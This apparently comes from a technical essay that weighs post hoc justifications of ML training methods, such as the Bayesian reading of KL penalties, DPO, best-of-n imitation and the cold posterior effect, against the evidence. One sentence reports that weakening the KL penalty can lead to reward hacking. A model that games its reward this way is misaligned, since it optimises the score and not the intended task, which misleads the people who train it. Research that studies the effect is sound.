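This reply repaired the theory, because it determined the dropout rate, which engineers had been tuning, and implied that the rate should fall as data accumulate. But ordinary dropout, with its rate fixed at one half, was no longer a good approximation to the posterior, so the theory now justified a modified method. The equivalence claim also went a long time without a direct test. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, listed dropout among many approximations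 that, as far as they knew, nobody had compared directly with the true posterior of a practical network.

### An earlier case: the cold posterior effect

Bayesian networks average the predictions of many weight settings θ, drawn from

p(θ | data) ∝ [ p(data | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule requires the temperature T to be 1. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the best-fitting weights. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers predicted much better at temperatures below 0.1, and that classifiers of film reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both did worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. A temperature of 0.1 counts every observation ten times, much as a β of 0.1 counts the reward ten times.

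Researchers had been adjusting the temperature for years. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight earlier papers that had used low temperatures or an equivalent weighting, two of them by accident, and knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. After they named the problem, other researchers proposed explanations.

**Data curation.** Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2020 that standard datasets contain only images whose labels several people agreed on. If S labelers independently chose the same label, its probability must be raised to the power S, and the right temperature is about 1/S. This explanation could be shown to be wrong, since a temperature below 0.1 would require more than ten labelers per image. It also implied that the best temperature should stay the same when training on a random part of the dataset.

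Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested these implications in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found no cold posterior effect when they trained on two curated image datasets without augmentation. The effect appeared when they trained on random subsets of one of these datasets, and it was stronger for smaller subsets. Artificial curation could produce the effect, but only when they filtered the test images as well. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) likewise describes curation as only a partial explanation.

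**Data augmentation.** Developers often train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, which breaks the assumption that every observation is independent. Without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues used 512 processors to sample the posterior far more accurately than usual, and their networks did well at T = 1. They called the effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". Noci and colleagues agreed that augmentation can cause the effect, but they had also produced it without augmentation on the small subsets. The prior matters more when there is less data, so they took this as strong evidence that the usual priors are poor.

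*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning that it fits even its training data too loosely. The paper calls cold posteriors a "fully Bayesian" remedy, while Wenzel and colleagues had described them as a sharp deviation from the Bayesian paradigm.

The curation and augmentation hypotheses count as attempts to repair the theory because each implied conditions under which the effect should disappear. The curation hypothesis mostly failed its tests, and the augmentation hypothesis passed some of its own. Some researchers may have wanted to defend Bayesian deep learning, as *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* suggests, but that motive wouldn't make their tests less informative.

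Saying only that the model is wrong does protect the theory from refutation. Noci and colleagues mention earlier statisticians who justified temperatures *above* 1 by saying the model was wrong, so the same explanation can justify temperatures on either side of 1 unless someone specifies what is wrong with the model. The underfitting account is partly open to refutation. A cold posterior effect in a model that didn't underfit would refute its main claim, but if every temperature counts as fully Bayesian, Bayesian theory no longer requires a temperature of 1, and that requirement is what made the effect surprising.

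Korbak and colleagues allowed any β to be absorbed into the reward from the outset, so their account of the KL penalty doesn't predict a corresponding value. To take the same risk as the Bayesians of 2020, a theorist would first calibrate the reward as a log probability and then predict that β = 1 works best. If lower values did better, the theorist would have to explain why.

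## Testing predictions the theory was not built to fit

Many people distrust a theory that someone worked out only after seeing the results, but philosophers of science disagree about whether this is reasonable. Some have held that only successful predictions support a theory, others that it makes no difference whether the theory or the evidence came first, and many take a position in between.

### Does it matter which came first?

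For example, suppose a quantity rises by one at each step, and slightly noisy measurements at steps 1 to 5 give 1.2, 1.8, 3.3, 3.7 and 5.1. A curve with five adjustable constants passes through all five points, while the best straight line misses all of them. For step 6, the line gives 5.9 and the curve gives 13.7. The curve has fitted the noise as well as the trend, which statisticians call overfitting.

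Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that *accommodation*, which means building a theory to fit known facts, is a bad method only when the theorist takes no precautions against overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because the theorist can't have overfitted the theory to a result they hadn't seen.

A formal reading of a training method has few constants to adjust, but the theorist makes other choices that can be used to fit what people already know about the method. For the KL penalty, the theorist had to choose which event counts as the evidence and what β means, and could have picked another theory altogether.

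The philosopher John Worrall argues that it doesn't matter when a fact was discovered. It supports a theory if the theorist didn't need it to build the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounted for the extra shift in 1915, and it had no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to get the right answer. Even a new fact can be worthless as evidence if the theorist sets a constant to match it.

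By Worrall's criterion, a fact that was already known can support a post hoc justification if the justification was not built to fit it. The fluency of text from penalized models does little to support the Bayesian reading, because Korbak and colleagues set out to explain it. The growth of reward with the square root of the divergence gives the reading modest support. It was already known in 2022, but it follows from the formula when scores are normally distributed, and Korbak and colleagues did not build the reading to fit it.

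### Hypothesizing after the results are known

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named one way of abusing accommodation. HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. Kerr reported survey data suggesting that some forms of it are common and that many researchers consider them improper. He listed twelve possible costs but conceded that whether they exceed the benefits was an open question. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that each of the twelve is misconceived, lacks evidence, or has other causes.

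Part of this dispute is about what counts as HARKing. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* separates three practices: building a hypothesis from the results, finding one in the literature afterwards, and leaving out hypotheses that failed. Theorists who interpret best-of-n sampling as quantilization are doing the second. Taylor published the theory years before anyone ran best-of-n on summaries, so she can't have adjusted it to fit. The risk comes from searching the literature, because with enough theories in print, one will resemble almost any method. The risk is greater if the theorist tried several theories and reports only the one that matched.

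Admitting that a theory came after the result avoids deceiving readers, but it doesn't reduce any overfitting. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, cites the view that lying about having predicted a result is akin to fabricating data. That judgment makes sense only if predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known one does. Korbak and colleagues named the earlier users of the penalty, so they didn't HARK (present a post hoc hypothesis as if it had come first), but readers still need evidence that wasn't used to choose the theory.

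It is sensible to test a theory on a prediction that the theorist didn't use to build or choose it, whether the result was known before or after the theory was proposed. If rival theories make the same prediction, its success won't favour any of them over the others.

### Adding noise after batch normalization

Batch normalization is a neural network layer that rescales each unit's values across the current batch of examples to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to reduce what they called *internal covariate shift*, the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers train. Each layer has to keep adapting to this change, so steadier inputs should speed up training.

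This theory was one of the main reasons for building the method, so it was not a post hoc justification. It correctly predicted that networks would train faster, but almost any account of why rescaling helps would have predicted the same.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested a more specific prediction, that if steady inputs cause the speed-up, disturbing them should undo it. They trained three versions of an image classifier, one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch normalization layer. The noise shifted and stretched every unit's values by amounts that changed at each training step, which made the inputs less stable than in the plain network. Yet the noisy network performed almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain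 one.

To check that the noise was strong enough to matter, the team added the same noise to the plain network, which then failed to train at all.

A defender who took this check to show that shift is clearly harmful and that batch normalization helps a network tolerate it would be proposing a new theory, since the original said that batch normalization reduces the shift. Santurkar and colleagues also tested the original claim with a broader measure of shift. They computed how much an update to the earlier layers changes a layer's gradient, which training uses to adjust that layer. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift. In a network of 25 purely linear layers, the version without batch normalization had almost no shift. With batch normalization, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, but the network still trained far better.

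They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. Several other ways of rescaling also smoothed the loss and helped training about as much, even though they made the layer inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. This supports the new explanation, but they never kept batch normalization in place while removing the smoothness, so their theory has not been tested as severely as the one it replaced.

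### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and co-authors interpreted this *in-context learning* as Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about what the task is. Models do better with more examples, as the theory implies, but so would any system that learns.

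Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a stricter requirement, the *martingale property*, for observations whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. A Bayesian who makes up further tosses by sampling from their own predictions learns nothing about the coin, so their prediction should stay the same on average.

For example, a Bayesian who starts with all biases of a coin equally likely and sees three heads in four tosses gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Their prediction for the toss after that rises to 5/7 if they imagine the next toss is a head and falls to 4/7 if they imagine a tail. They imagine a head two-thirds of the time, so the average is still 2/3.

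Falck and his co-authors gave several language models a series of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether the statistics stayed in the range expected of a Bayesian model:

| Data | Observations given | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 50 | 25 | Mostly in range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
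| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank with more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

Falck and colleagues largely ruled out an unusual prior in the models as the explanation for the theory's failed predictions, because the prior hardly matters after 50 observations. Replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured low values moved the expected range by only about 0.0001.

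They concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis, which seems right for the exact version of it. But some of their evidence is weaker because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one error. The violations over 100 generated outcomes could therefore come from a model that is nearly Bayesian at each step.

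The martingale property also applies only to a Bayesian who believes that order doesn't matter. A model trained on ordinary text, where order nearly always matters, might reasonably assign some probability to a pattern in a series of coin tosses. But if this defence allows any assumption about order, every possible sequence of predictions is Bayesian for some prior, and the theory rules nothing out.

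Later work has tried to find out how far the models depart from Bayesian inference, and why. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that reordering the same examples changes a model's predictions. They trace this to the positional encoding, the part of the network that records each token's position. They also compare the Bayesian theory with a rival theory that the model predicts the frequencies it has seen. Under the rival theory, a model that has seen three heads in three tosses would give heads a probability of 1, while the Bayesian in the example above would give 4/5. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially where the observed frequencies were extreme, as in this example.

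*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tested whether removing positional encoding restores the martingale property in transformers trained to choose between options with unknown payoffs. Removing it, along with some other changes to the network, eliminated the effect of order, but the models still failed every martingale test. This makes it doubtful that order sensitivity is the main reason for the violations, although these were not language models, and a test with a large sample can reject a theory over a tiny departure from it.

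Networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction do better. *Position* (2025) reports that they break the martingale property slightly for the first few generated observations and satisfy it after that. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages over different orders and filters out generated data that violate the Bayesian assumption. This may improve uncertainty estimates, but success with filtered data is not evidence that the unfiltered model is Bayesian.

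### The equal-odds test

The formula for the optimal model under the KL penalty makes a similarly strict prediction. For any two responses,

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes, so a response that was three times as likely as the other before training should still be three times as likely afterwards. This holds for every β, so nobody can rescue the prediction by adjusting β after seeing the result. Korbak and colleagues built their account without using any measurement of such odds, so the prediction also meets Worrall's condition.

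The test is useful because it can show that a trained model is not the posterior, but passing it would not favour the Bayesian reading over its rivals. Best-of-n sampling with random tie-breaking also preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses, as do the chi-squared penalty and the reversed penalty that some GRPO code applies by mistake. They all multiply the reference model's probability of a response by a number that depends only on the reward.

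In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked the formula in small simulations where the model could represent any distribution over the options. When two options had equal rewards and one started out 15 times as likely as the other, it stayed 15 times as likely. Another simulation had two good options with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the model's preference will switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

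*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes a failure in a model nearly as small. There are 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each token being 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so by the third token it has no access to the first. It can therefore not represent the optimal distribution. Training with exact gradients gave these results:

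| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Conditioning the reference model on correctness would give the six other correct sequences a combined probability of about 49%, but the trained model gave them almost none. Its limited memory only partly explains this, since other settings of the same model come almost twice as close to the conditioned distribution. Those settings produce more wrong answers, which the objective penalizes heavily when β is small. The optimization also contributes, because even a model that can represent the optimum collapsed at small β when it started from the reference model.

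*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses how this can happen when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its idealized model, which has no KL penalty, the correct solution that starts out most likely eventually ends up with all the probability, even though every correct solution earns the same reward.

A calculation for the simplest policy-gradient method shows the effect. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter per response and gives two correct responses probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong one 60%. Each correct response's parameter rises in proportion to how often the model produces that response, so the more common one gains faster. The odds between the two correct responses grow from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 24 to 1 at 99%. A KL penalty would eventually bring the odds back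 to 3 to 1, but its strength is proportional to β, so with a small β the run may end long before that.

### What happens to diversity

Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model, but the evidence from trained language models is mostly against this. GX-Chen and colleagues cite Kirk and co-authors (2023), among others, for the finding that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers usually report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below that of the original model.

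Both can happen, for example, when the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is then 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. A trained model that always solves one problem and never solves the other scores 50% on both measures.

The optimal model can't behave this way on the problems it was trained on. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula never lowers the probability of a correct answer, for any β. Pass@k should therefore be at least as high as before for every k. A fall in pass@k on training problems means the model is not the posterior. A fall on new problems is weaker evidence, because the formula doesn't describe how training generalizes. Some of these runs may also have had no penalty, or code that applied it wrongly.

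GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that the target itself lacks diversity. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the optimal model makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A model that collapses onto one answer at that setting has therefore optimized its objective correctly.

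Under the Bayesian formula, diversity survives only if β is large compared with the differences in reward, a condition that the general claim about the penalty leaves out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

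The other half of GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is less convincing as evidence of collapse. They count unchanged odds between equally rewarded answers as a lack of diversity because they want every good answer to have a high probability. Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep the original model's variety, so by their standard, leaving a ratio of 15 to 1 unchanged is a success.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to correct the imbalance. They add a bonus to the reward of each rarer good answer, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the most common good answer's reference probability to the rarer answer's. For a ratio of 15 with β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.27. They report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. Because the formula determined the size of the bonus, this result is better evidence for the formula than the penalty's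 original success was.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the divergence is to blame. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues think it is, because minimizing KL(π‖π\*) lets a model ignore parts of the target. They use other divergences to train towards the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that direction matters little for a model flexible enough to match its target, so the target needs fixing instead. The three-token experiment supports Kruszewski and colleagues where the model isn't flexible enough to match its target. It is less clear whether large language models are flexible enough in practice.

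Developers have also tried to restore diversity by weakening the penalty, which is odd if the penalty preserves diversity. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can improve pass@k, but it often makes training unstable and can lead to reward hacking or a lower pass@1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximizing average reward and describes the penalty as a counterforce that needs careful tuning. Pass@k is a poor test of whether the penalty preserves diversity, because it rises with accuracy as well as with diversity.

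The equal-odds test would be more informative. An experimenter could choose maths problems that the reference model solves by two different methods, reward every correct answer equally, and count how often each method appears before and after training. A thousand correct answers before training and a thousand after would usually be enough to distinguish odds of 3 to 1 from 4 to 1. The experimenter should check the penalty's code first, then repeat the run at several values of β, since the formula predicts unchanged odds at every value. The experimenter should also do a run without the penalty, because if the odds stay the same in that run, something else may be preserving them. A learned reward model seldom gives two responses the same score, but the change in their log odds should still equal the difference in reward divided by β.

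## Judging whether a later justification does useful work

A post hoc justification does useful work if accepting it would lead someone to make a different decision that turns out well. The second condition is needed because false theories also change decisions. For example, anyone who believed that batch normalization works by stabilizing each layer's inputs had a reason to look for other ways to stabilize them, and would probably have wasted their time.

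Developers adopted the KL penalty and best-of-n because they worked, so developers learn nothing new from a formal reading that implies only that these methods work. Outsiders can also check whether a reading changed a decision, by looking for a setting that someone now chooses differently or an algorithm that didn't exist before. Claims that a reading gives "insight" are much harder to check, and they usually come from the theorist.

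Useful justifications mostly affect four kinds of decision:

- Setting a parameter. The Bayesian account of dropout led to a version that learns its own dropout rate.
- Building a new method. InferenceTimePessimism came out of a theory of why best-of-n fails at large n.
- Anticipating a failure. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, no choice of β gives protection, so developers have a reason to study the largest errors before relying on the penalty.
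- Correcting an error. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n turned out to be only an upper bound, so anyone comparing methods at equal divergence may need to recalculate.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* is a borderline case. It gives the Bayesian result as a reason to use the penalty, and adds that for most of the conditions people want RLHF to impose, nobody wants the reward maximized without limit. A reader persuaded by this would keep the penalty, but that decision hardly matters if stopping early gives much the same model, as the paper suggests it often does.

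### Relabelling and mathiness

Some justifications only rename the parts of a method. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner warns that names such as "reward", "optimal" and "simplicity prior" bring in meanings that nobody has argued for. He quotes Drew McDermott's 1976 advice to AI researchers, which says that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "understand" has assumed what they need to show. They should call it G0034 instead and see whether they can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

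Suppose we replace the Bayesian names with letters, calling the reference model S, the exponentiated reward W and the optimal model T. T is still S multiplied by W and rescaled, and two equally rewarded responses still have the same odds relative to each other as they had under S. But we can no longer conclude that β should be 1, because that depends on W being the probability of a real event. Calling the reward "evidence" therefore gives developers who build it as a log probability a reason to set β to 1, but adds nothing for developers who tune β by trial and error.

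Turner concedes that some of these terms are useful. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks the terms do little harm to people who have done technical work with them for long enough to drop the associations. That is plausible for specialists, but people who have never trained a model also read these justifications, including some policymakers.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a related problem called *mathiness*, in which mathematics impresses readers or obscures the argument instead of clarifying it. The term comes from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that leaves room for slippage between words and symbols. One of the paper's examples is the article that introduced Adam, a very popular algorithm for training neural networks. That article included a convergence theorem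 for convex problems, although it was mainly about non-convex ones, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Most developers kept using Adam, so the theorem can't have been their main reason for choosing it.

Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work among the examples. Steinhardt cites a theoretical discussion in one of his papers that had little bearing on the algorithm it accompanied. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. If reviewers do this, finding a derivation in a paper is weak evidence that anybody uses it.

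A rough test of whether a theorem is useful is to ask what readers would do differently without it. People would train with Adam exactly as before if they didn't have its convergence theorem. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm passes the test, because designers need it to work out how small q can be for a given base rate of harm.

### Value that changes no decision

One objection is that this criterion undervalues unification and teaching. In the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, Korbak says that KL penalties "aren't a hack" and presents training with a penalty and filtering a model's output as two approximations to the same posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* points out that the proof is mathematically the same one that justifies variational inference in general. A student who already knows that proof can get the optimum of the penalized objective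 without a new derivation.

Much of this value would eventually affect decisions. Students who have learned the unified account should make fewer mistakes, which a teacher could measure. Unification also lets people apply a technique from one field in another, as Jaques and colleagues did with the entropy term. But even if none of this happens, it is worth knowing why two methods agree. The criterion is only for deciding how much weight to give a justification when choosing what to build.

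Any judgment that a theory is not useful is provisional, because a result can go unused for years. The OpenAI team wrote down the formula for the optimal model in 2019 but used it only to evaluate their training. Four years later, a group at Stanford turned it into one of the most widely used ways of training on human preferences.

### Turning the formula around

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which learns from comparisons directly. Its derivation takes four steps:

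1. Start from the optimal model for a reward r, which is π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Assume, as in ordinary reward-model training, that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))). This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference.
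4. Replace π\* with the network in training, π, and make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

If y₁ is the response that the labeler preferred, the loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−m)), where

m = β log [π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)]

The cancellation makes the method practical, because computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response to the prompt. In the three-response example with β = 1, log(π\*/ρ) is −0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 1.44 for C. These values are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z, so the differences between them equal the differences between the rewards.

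Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Any reward function can be written as such a log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. During training, each comparison counts for more when the model's implied rewards rank the two responses in the wrong order. A simpler loss without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

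Rafailov et al. tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at each level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. If both methods had reached the optimum, they would have tied, so PPO evidently fell short of it. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

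The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The team couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting that made a public PPO model do better than the base Pythia-2.8B model, which had no preference training. They instead used the best of 128 responses as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well as that or better.

### Formula or interpretation?

None of the four steps mentions a prior, evidence or a posterior, so someone who thought the Bayesian reading was a mistake could still have derived DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise names the closed-form solution as the key idea.

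The citations in the DPO paper also suggest that the Bayesian reading wasn't needed. For the formula, Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal, a 2019 paper on advantage-weighted regression, the distribution-matching paper by Korbak and colleagues, and a 2023 paper on other divergences. The paper that argues for the Bayesian reading isn't in their reference list. They mention control as inference only after the derivation, to diagnose why PPO is unstable.

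The DPO paper's statement of contributions is unusually specific about where the method came from. Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafael Rafailov proposed using language models as reward models in discussions with Eric Mitchell, and then derived the objective. On this evidence, DPO came from the equivalence between the penalized objective and its closed-form optimum. The argument Korbak and colleagues added in 2022, that this optimum is best understood as updated belief, seems to have played no part. The Bayesian tradition may still have helped indirectly, since Sergey Levine wrote the 2018 account of control as inference and co-wrote the 2019 regression paper.

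### Where DPO departs from its theory

Rafailov and colleagues write that the usual objective can be "optimized exactly" with their loss. This is true of the mathematical optimum, given enough comparisons, a flexible enough network and labelers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't describe what a finite training run achieves.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how far trained models fall short. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied forgetting.) Their measure, *ranking accuracy*, is how often a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They also derived the ranking accuracy of a perfectly optimized model. If a share α of raters prefer y₁, then at the optimum

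π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

They calculated the ideal for a range of β and compared its median with the accuracy of four public models:

| | Accuracy | Median ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Median ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
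| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The adjustment is there because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. But developers don't sample from the adjusted probabilities, so neither measure is ideal.

Low ranking accuracy alone would not contradict the theory, because even the optimal model can rank some pairs wrongly. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and 75% of raters choose the preferred one. With β at 1, the optimal model multiplies the preferred response's odds by 3, so the rejected response should still be about 33 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the preferred response should become about 590 times as likely as the rejected one. The departure from theory is the gap between the observed accuracy and the optimal model's accuracy.

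The loss function helps to explain the gap. With β still at 0.1, suppose training improves the preferred response's odds 20-fold, from 1 to 100 to 1 to 5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, and the model's implied rewards now favour the preferred response, but the model is still five times as likely to produce the rejected one. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and found that training rarely flipped a wrong ranking in practice.

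The gap may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. When a few raters all choose the same response, the estimated α is 1 and the formula requires infinite odds, although a larger group might have included some disagreement. Some of the test comparisons may also have differed from the models' training data, but Chen and colleagues report that ranking accuracy stays low even on training data.

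Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once a model had moved far from the reference model. DPO can therefore improve a model's responses without producing the distribution in its derivation. The equivalence claim fails for the trained models, but Chen and colleagues used the formula itself to measure that failure.

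*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) questions another assumption, that one reward function describes all labelers. It proves that when there are different types of users, no algorithm can learn which responses have the highest average reward across users from comparisons without information about who made them. For example, suppose 60% of users rate A two points above B, and 40% rate B six points above A. A random user then picks A about 53% of the time, although B is better by 1.2 points on average. DPO trained on the pooled comparisons would favour A, and so would RLHF with an ordinary reward model, because both assume a single reward function.

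### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Once theorists had worked out the distribution of best-of-n, developers could train a model to sample from it directly instead of drawing n responses for every prompt. Three teams published such methods within about two months in 2024.

Gui and colleagues called theirs BoNBoN. Simply imitating the winning responses, which requires no theory, barely improved on the reference model. So they also used the worst response in each batch. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹, which changes the log odds between two responses by (n − 1)(log u₁ − log u₂). For the best and worst of n draws, this averages

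(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

BoNBoN trains the model towards this change. Developers would normally tune the loss parameter β, but here it has to equal one divided by twice the average change. With n at 8, the average change is 18.15, so β is about 0.028. The team used change in response length as a sign of unwanted drift. In dialogue tests with n at 8, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than other training methods for a given change in length.

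*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) instead minimizes the divergence KL(π‖best-of-n). In its experiments on controlled generation and summarization, best-of-n performed best. The paper's method came closest to it and beat standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, while using 1/n of the compute that best-of-n needs per response.

They describe their approach as analogous to variational inference, and the analogy is close. Let u be the probability that a response outscores one draw from the reference model. If there are no ties, uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that it outscores n − 1 fresh draws, so best-of-n is an exact Bayesian update on that event. Minimizing the divergence from the best-of-n distribution is the same as training with a KL penalty, a reward of (n − 1) log u, and β = 1. The strict version of the Bayesian reading therefore fixes β here, although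 the event only concerns the reward model's scores.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of both directions of the divergence to balance covering the whole target against concentrating on its most likely parts. Gemma models trained with BOND beat those trained with other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks. To save computation, BOND proceeds in rounds and measures each round against an anchor model that changes during training. If each round's target is best-of-n relative to the latest anchor, the cap compounds as it does in other chained training.

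The cap of n does not apply to any of these methods, because a trained imitator can give any response any probability. Someone who chose best-of-16 for its guarantee would lose that guarantee by switching to a model trained to imitate it, even if the two had almost the same average reward.

### Sampling the posterior directly

Korbak's post also proposes that developers sample the target distribution with a slow algorithm and check whether they like the results before training.

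Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, published an algorithm that could do this, called QAlign. It uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making many small random changes to a starting point. For each prompt, QAlign works as follows:

1. Generate a response with the language model.
2. Choose a random position in it, keep the text before that position and let the model rewrite the rest.
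3. Accept the new version with probability e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length/new length), or always if this exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return the most common final answer among the versions.

With β at 0.5, a new version of the same length that scores one point lower has a 14% chance of being accepted. The method uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so Z cancels, as it does in DPO. The language model's probabilities also cancel, so the method works on models available only through a paid interface. As the number of steps grows, the samples converge to the optimal distribution for that prompt.

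The team tested it on Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 responses per question. The scores are percentages:

| | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | QAlign | DPO model with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
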